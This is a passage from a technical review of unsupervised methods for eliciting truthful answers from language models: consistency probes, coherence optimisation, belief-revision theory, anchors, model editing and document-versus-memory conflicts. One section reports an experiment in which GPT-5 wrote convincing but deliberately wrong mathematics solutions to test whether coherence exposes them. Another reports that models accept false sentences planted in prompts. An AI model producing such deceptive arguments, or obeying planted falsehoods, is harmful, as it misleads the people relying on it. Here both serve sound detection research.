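The two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. A probe that ignores the facts can therefore score as well as a perfect detector of truth. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, for any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, some probe sorts them that way with the same loss. This second proof uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.

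The proofs show that such probes exist but don't guarantee that training will find them. A model's activations may not clearly encode the number of letters, and the probes in these experiments can detect only fairly simple patterns. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tested what the method finds in practice.

They began with film reviews, which the method could sort into positive and negative. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many runs, the probe instead separated the prompts by their last word with 100% accuracy.

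In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of each review. Farquhar and colleagues chose these opinions at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, by explaining that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would give, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

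Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not be tracking Alice's opinion itself. When the prompt states her opinion, for instance, the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. In both cases, the probe detects something other than the right answer.

They expect stricter consistency conditions to help only partly. Such conditions would probably rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but a character's beliefs can be as consistent as true ones. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. This is the alternative systems objection, with the rival systems all inside one model.

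### When another feature is more prominent than truth

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' criticism. It rules out features that the model can't easily recognise, and ICM scored 77% on GSM8K and 91% on TruthfulQA, compared with 67% and 63% for contrast-consistent search. But a character's opinions or a political position may be just as easy for the model to predict as the truth.

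Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In place of ICM, they used a simpler method called bootstrapping, in which a model labels some examples, then relabels them over several rounds, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues report that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that bootstrapping gives labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Canavan and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search and several other kinds of probe.

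In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt added that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more prominent to the model.

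Political statements gave a clearer result. Each was labeled for factual correctness and for left or right leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. Every method's labels matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt was about leaning, as they should. But nearly every method, including bootstrapping, the one most like ICM, still matched leaning better when the prompt was about correctness. The only exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the model's activations.

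Bootstrapping did better on comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, bootstrapping's labels matched explicitness better than toxicity, while the other methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. So a prompt can sometimes direct the search to the intended concept, but the political statements show that this doesn't always work. These tests used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might label the intended concept more often.

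One proposed remedy is to remove the distracting feature from the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) does this by sorting the activations into groups and adjusting each group separately before training the probe. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems that included the professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

The methods also gave confident labels to statements that have no correct label, so confident labels are not a sign that the questions have answers. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A method should ideally give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Their measure equals 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 100% if nearly all the variation is within the mathematics.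 Every unsupervised method scored below 60%. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is unrealistic, and that some methods simply separated the mathematics from the politics.

### Why predictable answers can be true

A method that uses no correct labels could easily have settled on wrong answers, so its successes still need an explanation. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the information about which answers are correct comes from the text on which the model was originally trained. On their account, this text serves as an answer key, and the search for coherence applies what the model learned from it to new questions.

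They define coherence as the joint predictability of a set of answers under the pretrained model. This differs from consistency with mutual support, because it requires no explicit rules:

coherence = log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer | first answer) + …

and so on through all the questions. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give the whole set. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

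Qiu and colleagues illustrate the definition with sauces. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, with a score of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the others. But when each food is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin.

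As with the bird that was probably not a penguin, the most coherent set of answers isn't the most accurate on average. Answering mayonnaise for both gets an average of 0.6 answers right, while answering mustard and ketchup gets 0.7.

Coherence also measures how briefly one can describe a set of answers. A set with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so the mayonnaise answers take 1.74 bits and each alternative takes 2.51. Learning theorists often prefer short descriptions, because a simple pattern that fits many known answers is less likely to fit them by chance. Qiu and colleagues use this idea to prove a minimum level of accuracy.

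Their method chooses the answers that best fit N known correct answers, after a penalty for length of description. Let B be the number of bits the pretrained model needs to describe all the correct answers. With a probability of at least 99%, their formula gives approximately

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4B + 16) ÷ N].

If N is 10,000 known answers and B is 100 bits, accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 80%. If the truth is less probable under the model and B is 1,000 bits, the guaranteed minimum falls to 37%. With only 400 known answers, even 100 bits gives no guarantee.

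Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is that the guaranteed minimum is highest when description length is measured with the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that produces the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available choice because it has learned from the largest sample of text.

The theorem assumes that the method also uses a random sample of correct answers. It applies only to guarantees that hold with such extremely high probability that the allowance for bad luck outweighs the length of the description. It also concerns the worst case, so a method with the best guaranteed minimum may do worse than another in typical cases. Qiu and colleagues haven't compared their method with the alternatives. They also point out that one can lower any valid minimum and then call a method optimal for the lower figure.

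ICM doesn't use a sample of correct answers, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can give the same result with a suitable number of new questions, because the pretrained model already contains the information from its training text. They argue for this informally but don't prove it.

### Coherent falsehoods

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a search for coherence might find a conspiracy theory. They reply that the search begins with a model that has learned a great deal about the world, so most of the coherent falsehoods are improbable from the start. They say the method works only if the truth is more coherent under the pretrained model than the average set of answers the model would produce. Otherwise, the search may find answers that are coherent but false.

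This requirement isn't strong enough, because the search selects the most coherent set of answers, and the truth could be more coherent than average without being the most coherent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% to a shared misconception about bulls, 20% to the truth, and 1% to each of 30 other sets of answers. The truth takes 2.3 bits to describe, and the average for sets drawn from the model is about 3.0, so the truth meets the requirement. But the search chooses the misconception, which takes only 1 bit.

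The theory therefore explains why ICM succeeds on some subjects, but it does not predict success on all of them. A search for coherence can correct scattered mistakes when the training text makes the true answers fit together better than any rival set. If the text instead makes a false set fit together best, a better search would find that set more reliably.

Qiu and colleagues report an experiment in which coherence revealed errors that a direct judgment missed. They asked GPT-5 to write both honest solutions and convincing but wrong solutions to difficult mathematics problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then assessed them. It assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones when it assessed each solution alone. But when it assessed about five related solutions together, the honest ones raised one another's probability more than the deceptive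 ones did. They suggest that a deceptive argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with other work on the subject. They caution that the deceptive solutions were written on request, and that other kinds of deception might not show the same pattern.

They also tested coherence as a way to improve answers. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 100 GSM8K problems, then revised its answers over 40 rounds. In each round, the software put a random share of the current answers in the prompt and had the model answer the remaining questions again. Accuracy on 200 separate test questions rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, depending on the share. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with its own prompts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but the procedure may have brought out an ability the model already had.

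### Too much coherence

Maximising coherence can also make answers worse. In early versions of this experiment, Qiu and colleagues found that the answers sometimes converged on a narrow set that was highly coherent but performed poorly. To prevent this, they generated half of the new answers without the revised answers in the model's prompt, which kept the search closer to its starting point.

Even then, the last round was not the best in most runs. With one setting, accuracy on the 100 problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% by the last round, but accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%. Part of this gap is due to chance, since the best of 40 noisy results is bound to be higher than a typical one. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment and averaged the runs before choosing the best round, accuracy peaked at 45.7% and ended at 44.9%, so any late decline was small.

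Another experiment shows more clearly what the search can do to good answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the emotional answers hardly changed, while the scientific answers came to resemble them, adopting a style that didn't suit scientific questions. The model ended up describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose this example partly because the effect was so strong, and they measured style, not correctness.

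The theory of Qiu and colleagues predicts that accuracy can suffer without limit when the new questions concern a subject that the training text barely covers. Little information then constrains the search, and the answers mainly have to agree with one another. The researchers recommend using fewer questions, choosing less strictly for coherence, or stopping early. But knowing when to stop requires measuring accuracy or some other desired quality, which the coherence score can't do.

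### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler way to train on agreement is to have a model answer each question many times, then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers that match the majority, which makes them more likely. Unlike ICM, which compares labels for different statements, this method compares only repeated answers to the same question, so it doesn't check whether an answer is consistent with the model's answers to other questions.

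Suppose a model repeatedly answers 100 questions and is right 50% of the time on average. On 60 of the questions, its most common answer is the right one. If training makes the model always give what was initially its most common answer, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. On the other 40 questions, the model now gives the same wrong answer every time, although it may sometimes have been right before. Further training for agreement can't correct these mistakes.

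In real training, what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others. This could help if a method that works on easy problems also works on harder ones. It could also lead to a version of the trivial solution, since a model that answered "1" to every question would always agree with itself and receive the full reward.

Ding's results for GPT-4.1 suggest how often such rewards could reinforce mistakes. Nearly half of the largest model's highly consistent answers to the science questions were wrong according to the answer key, so a majority-vote reward would have strengthened a wrong answer on at least 37% of the questions. The model would already have received most of the available reward on those questions, so the reward would have given little sign of a problem.

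Researchers have also trained models to give less varied answers without counting votes. Wen and colleagues note that several 2025 studies did this, mainly in mathematics and coding and with particular Qwen models. They cite evidence that even random rewards raised Qwen's test scores but not Llama's, and they attribute the effect to test material in Qwen's training text. If random rewards also raise the scores, an improvement in these models is not evidence that agreement identified the right answers.

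## What information from outside the belief set adds

Searching for agreement among a model's answers can bring out information in its training text, but it can't add missing information or correct the text's errors. That requires an *anchor*, which is information that fixes a belief, or gives it a weight, independently of its agreement with the model's other beliefs.

### Consolidation and revision

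Logicians treat removing a contradiction and taking in new information as different operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the standard theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory, called AGM after their initials, represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. *Revision* adds a new sentence to the set and removes old ones where consistency requires it.

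Under the Success postulate, AGM revision always accepts the new sentence, whether or not it is true. The encyclopedia calls this the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, because a person may reasonably find some statements too implausible to believe on any evidence.

AGM has no good way to describe how to repair beliefs that are already inconsistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent set that includes all its consequences contains every sentence. All such sets are therefore identical, and you can't tell from them what the person believed before.

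A *belief base* avoids this problem by listing only the sentences that a person holds independently. It can contain both "a whale is a fish" and "a whale is not a fish" without containing every other sentence. In 1991, Sven Ove Hansson introduced *consolidation*, which uses no new information and makes an inconsistent base consistent by removing some of its more dispensable sentences.

Consolidation removes a sentence and can leave the person with no opinion about it. A solver that repairs a model's answers also removes beliefs, but when it flips a label in BeliefBank it adds the opposite belief, because the label "false" is itself a belief. A contradiction is a reason to doubt the beliefs involved, but it is usually a much weaker reason to adopt the opposite of a particular one. Hofweber and colleagues write that rationality may demand that contradictory beliefs change without providing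 a recipe for how to change them.

Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs that are least useful in inquiry, which usually means keeping laws of nature and giving up single observations. But useful beliefs can be false. An eighteenth-century chemist following this advice could have kept the phlogiston theory and discarded a measurement that contradicted it.

Later theories dropped the Success postulate and let a person reject new information. The last column of this table gives rough equivalents for a solver.

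| Operation | Treatment of a new sentence | Equivalent in a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | There is no new sentence | Only the model's answers and the rules count |
| AGM revision | Always accept it | An infinite penalty for rejecting it |
| Semi-revision | Accept it only if it has more value than the beliefs it contradicts | A finite penalty for rejecting it |
| Screened revision | Reject it if it contradicts a core belief | An infinite penalty for giving up a core belief |
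| Credibility-limited revision | Accept it only if it is on a list of credible sentences | A filter that runs before the solver |

### How many anchors a belief set needs

All mammals, and only mammals, have mammary glands and three bones in each middle ear. The sentences "whales are mammals", "whales have mammary glands" and "whales have three bones in each middle ear" must therefore all be true or all be false. A cluster like this has two consistent labellings, and the rules give no reason to choose one over the other.

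A second cluster, about whether penguins are birds, also has two consistent labellings. If no rule connects the clusters, there are four combinations. In general, k unconnected clusters have

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵏ

consistent labellings. Ten clusters have 1,024, of which only one is entirely correct.

An anchor that fixes the label of one sentence also fixes the labels of every other sentence in its cluster, which halves the number of possible labellings. Three anchors in different clusters leave 128 labellings, and ten leave one. All ten are needed because a cluster without an anchor still has two possible labellings. A second anchor in the same cluster doesn't reduce the number further, but it can expose a mistake in the first.

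This is the most favourable case, because the rules work in both directions. The rule "if whales are fish, whales have gills" works in only one direction. Learning that whales have no gills would show that they are not fish, but learning that they are not fish would not show whether they have gills, since tadpoles are not fish and have gills. Most of BeliefBank's rules also work in only one direction, so a connected group of its sentences may need several anchors.

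Confidence weights let the solver choose among the consistent labellings without changing how many there are. Suppose the weights lead to the right choice in 80% of clusters and the errors are independent. With ten clusters and no anchors, the solver gets eight right on average but gets all ten right only 11% of the time. Three correct anchors, each in a different cluster, raise the average to 8.6 and the chance of getting all ten right to 21%.

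Someone who can check only a few sentences should consider both the size of a cluster and the chance that its labels are wrong. If a cluster of 40 sentences has a 20% chance of being wrong, checking one of them corrects eight labels on average. Checking one sentence in a cluster of five with a 50% chance of being wrong corrects only 2.5 on average, even though that cluster is more likely to be wrong.

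An anchor does not affect beliefs that no rule connects to it, and a list of labels may not show which beliefs are connected. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, but Bob also believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

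### Where anchors enter the calculation

Different kinds of anchor change different parts of the solver's total penalty.

| Anchor | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved sentence or an observation | Adds a sentence that the solver must treat as true | Reference sentences in ConCoRD |
| A checked rule | Determines which constraints count | BeliefBank's hand-filtered rules |
| Labelled facts used for tuning | Set the sizes of the weights | BeliefBank's 1,072 facts about seven animals and plants |
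| A human correction | Replaces a label | Corrections after BeliefBank's first batch |

Suppose five sentences must share a label. The model affirms three of them with weight 0.8 each and denies two with weight 0.9 each. Labelling all five true has a penalty of 1.8, and labelling them all false has a penalty of 2.4, so the solver labels them true. If someone then observes that one of the five is false, labelling it true carries an infinite penalty. The solver now labels all five false, even though the model affirmed three of them.

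Confirming that a rule is true usually isn't enough to show which beliefs are true. "If whales are fish, whales have gills" is a true rule, but a model can satisfy it by labelling both parts true or both parts false. But rules determine which other beliefs a confirmed belief affects, and a bad rule can lead from a true belief to a false one. For example, the rule that birds can fly leads from "penguins are birds" to "penguins can fly."

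Labelled facts can correct a model's confidence without settling any particular answer in the belief set. Suppose someone checks 100 answers that a model gave with 90% confidence and finds that only 60 are right. With log-odds weights, the penalty for overruling such an answer should fall from 2.20 to 0.41. This correction holds on average, and only for similar questions. Facts about seven animals and plants may be a good guide to a model's reliability on 85 others, but a poor guide to its reliability on law.

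BeliefBank and ConCoRD used outside information even in the tests where they appeared to work only from a model's own answers. People filtered BeliefBank's rules, and both teams tuned their systems on labelled data. ConCoRD's setting for the balance between answers and constraints runs from 0 (constraints only) to 1 (answers only). Tuning set it to about 0.75 and 0.80 for the two Macaw models on animals and plants, but to 0.21 for LXMERT on questions about pictures. Mitchell and colleagues found that this setting needed careful tuning, because with some values no confidence threshold for the relations gave good results. They needed labelled examples to find out which values to avoid.

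### Tests with added facts

Mitchell and colleagues also tested ConCoRD with an anchor for each of 2,713 questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in reference documents. A T5 question-answering model produced four candidate answers to each question. The software then retrieved a relevant sentence from the document that contained the answer and fixed that sentence as true. The inference model judged whether the sentence supported or contradicted each candidate, and the solver chose one.

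| Model | Model's first choice | With the added sentence | Best of the four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 20.7 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| T5-Large | 31.4 | 32.8 | 39.3 |
| T5-3B | 33.2 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

The scores are F1 percentages, but F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one. The last column shows the score for always choosing the best candidate. The added sentences produced 18% to 24% of the possible gain.

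When asked for Australia's first capital, the model chose Canberra, but the added sentence described Melbourne as the initial capital, and ConCoRD correctly changed the answer to Melbourne. On a question about when an embryo implants, ConCoRD's change lowered the score. The expected answer, "around 9 days after ovulation", was not among the candidates, and the added sentence mentioned both 9 days and a range of 6 to 12 days.

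A true and relevant sentence is of limited use unless the inference model recognises how it relates to the right answer and a good candidate answer is available. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because the questions and reference sentences are more complex than the statements in their other experiments.

Kassner and colleagues briefly tested human correction in BeliefBank. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected every false belief in the set, six on average. The system then answered the remaining questions as before. The final F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher than the corrected beliefs alone could explain, so the corrections also improved other beliefs.

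BeliefBank's answers were already 98% consistent after the first batch, so the few remaining contradictions would have been a poor guide to which beliefs were false. The person could instead use their knowledge of animals and plants to find the errors. Kassner and colleagues describe the result as preliminary, and they don't report whether correcting six randomly chosen errors later would have helped as much.

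### Changing a fact inside the model

A solver applies explicit rules to extend an anchor to related beliefs, whereas editing a fact in the model itself may leave those beliefs unchanged. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) compares an edited model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates every probability in proportion to the evidence. Hofweber and colleagues discuss this experiment on artificial text when they ask whether language models are rational. Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) about an invented world. The text used real names and properties from Wikidata, with known connections between some of the properties, such as where people studied affecting their likely occupation.

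They then gave the model new facts by adjusting its weights. In one case, they changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the invented world, this made her most likely occupation politician instead of Hollywood producer. The model learned the new place of study but did not update her occupation.

After edits that should have changed a connected fact, the model gave the edited answer 100% of the time. But its answers about the connected facts matched the Bayesian reasoner's only 1% of the time, compared with 97% before the edits. The edits hardly changed its answers about other people and things. The model often failed even to accept the new sentence when the words "is true" followed it.

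The model was very small and had learned only this artificial language, so a larger model might do better. But Hase and colleagues note that earlier studies of ordinary pretrained models also found that edits often fail to carry over to related facts. Most tests of editing replace true answers with false ones, so they provide little evidence of how well the methods correct mistakes.

In Hase and colleagues' test, a new fact came with a stated amount of evidence. The Bayesian reasoner counted the fact either as 1,000 observations or as just enough observations to make it at least 95% probable. In ordinary editing tests, a request such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence. The researchers argue that this leaves the right response undefined, because a model should accept corrections from its developers but resist falsehoods from untrustworthy users.

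Even a trustworthy fact may not determine what else to believe. Someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from some third country. Hase and colleagues also point out that the right response depends on background beliefs, so two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

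### When a document contradicts the model

Many current systems get their anchors through *retrieval*, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A model's answers to differently worded questions may contradict each other, a document may contradict what the model learned in training, or two documents may contradict each other. Belief repair was designed for the first kind.

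Recent models usually accept a document that contradicts them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Before each question, the prompt stated a wrong answer as a fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These models behaved almost as the Success postulate requires.

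The same sentence had less influence when the model had already answered the question and was then told that a new source disagreed. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models followed it less often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 84.6% of the questions about the least popular subjects, but on 53.8% of those about the most popular.

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they nearly always did. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

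Trusting a document about an obscure film over a vague memory is often reasonable. Because every added sentence in the experiment was wrong, the results don't show whether the models can tell good documents from bad ones. Popularity is also an imperfect guide to when a model should resist a document. A model has probably seen a common misconception many times, so the same tendency could make the model resist correction.

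Coherence can make a document more persuasive even when it is false. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies that seemed to disagree. In one, researchers replaced a name in a genuine passage but left the surrounding details, which still fit the original name, and models ignored the change about 47% of the time. In the other, fluent passages written to support the false answer persuaded models about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence, since models could use the inconsistency in the altered passages to reject the false name, but the fluent passages had no such inconsistency.

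Retrieved text can also affect beliefs it has no logical connection to. Jeripity Venkata cites a study in which adding a passage made models disregard their trained answers in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. In a solver, by contrast, a sentence can't change a belief unless a rule connects the two.

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the term *compliance* for cases where a retrieved document determines the answer despite contradicting what the model would otherwise say. The alternative is *resolution*, in which the system has to detect the disagreement and decide which side to accept. To decide well, it needs some estimate of how reliable the document is.

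### False anchors and unreliable sources

The same rules that spread a correct anchor label to other sentences also spread a wrong one. Suppose the model's own answers lead to the right labels for a cluster of 20 sentences 80% of the time, and a source that is right 70% of the time labels one of those sentences. If the solver treats the source's label as certain, it gets the cluster right 70% of the time, so the average number of correct labels falls from 16 to 14. If it instead weighted the two by their log-odds, 1.39 for the model's combined answers and 0.85 for the source, it would keep the model's labels.

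Even with good weights for each source, the solver can go wrong if it counts one mistaken idea several times. Four of the model's answers that are each 70% reliable have a combined weight of 3.39, enough to outweigh a document that is 95% reliable (weight 2.94). If all four answers come from the same idea, the solver should count them only once and favor the document.

A second source can be used to check the first. If two independent sources are each right 90% of the time on true-or-false questions, they agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the system can look for more evidence. This works only if the sources don't share their errors. For example, a web page with the false claim that red enrages bulls is outside the belief set, but the model may have learned the mistake from that page.

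Models already favour some sources over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. The people, places and organisations were fictional, so the answers couldn't have come from the models' training data. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

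The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences, even though the repetition added no evidence. Further training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

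These results show which sources the models favour but not whether those sources are more accurate, because neither version of an invented fact is true. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it less than half the probability, and several gave it almost none. That option would have been a sensible response to two equally plausible tables with no stated source.

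Judging the credibility of outside documents doesn't necessarily help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) presents a method for identifying conflicts between a model's claims and retrieved documents. The method treats all documents equally, whether standard references or conspiracy websites. In a small experiment, a model first judged how trustworthy the documents were and then rewrote its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

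Information about a source can also give someone a reason to drop beliefs that contradict nothing. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a historical novel. They should stop relying on it for either belief, even though the two beliefs are consistent with each other and with everything else they believe. A solver that only checks for contradictions would keep both beliefs.

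### Observations that do not reach the cause

Good measurements can ground some of a model's beliefs about a problem but not the ones it needs to explain or solve it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, using GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of ten rounds, the model read some measurements, proposed a cause for poor performance, chose an action from a fixed list and then saw the result.

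One task was to make ten small programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. The measurements gave only indirect evidence of what happened inside the processor. The other task was to improve the training of a small neural network that classified images. For this task, the model received direct measurements of the network's errors and the stability of its training. Chacón Sartori recorded how often the action improved the result and how often the measurements changed as the model's explanation predicted.

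| Task | Action improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training the network | 60% | 90% |

With one program, the model proposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor doesn't find data in its fast memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup apparently had some other cause. In the network task, the model correctly identified that a change of training method had made training unstable. It responded by limiting the size of each adjustment, but the network's error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

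The network measurements were good anchors for the diagnosis, but they did not establish which action would help, which would have required evidence about the actions' effects. In the compiler task, the running time showed that an action had worked but not why, so several incompatible explanations could fit the same result.

Chacón Sartori required the model to present its observations, hypothesis and action in a fixed format, and assumed that this made every explanation coherent. The experiment doesn't measure coherence, so its results can't show whether the correct explanations were more coherent than the incorrect ones.

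The comparison between the tasks is also uncertain. The compiler task offered 12 actions and the network task 24, and there is more established advice about speeding up simple programs than about training networks. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that these differences might explain part of the pattern, and estimates that the rates at which explanations matched could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points. The success rates also seem sensitive to the set-up. In another compiler test, which varied how many past rounds the model could see, the average success rate of its actions peaked at 33%, compared with 72% in the main experiment.
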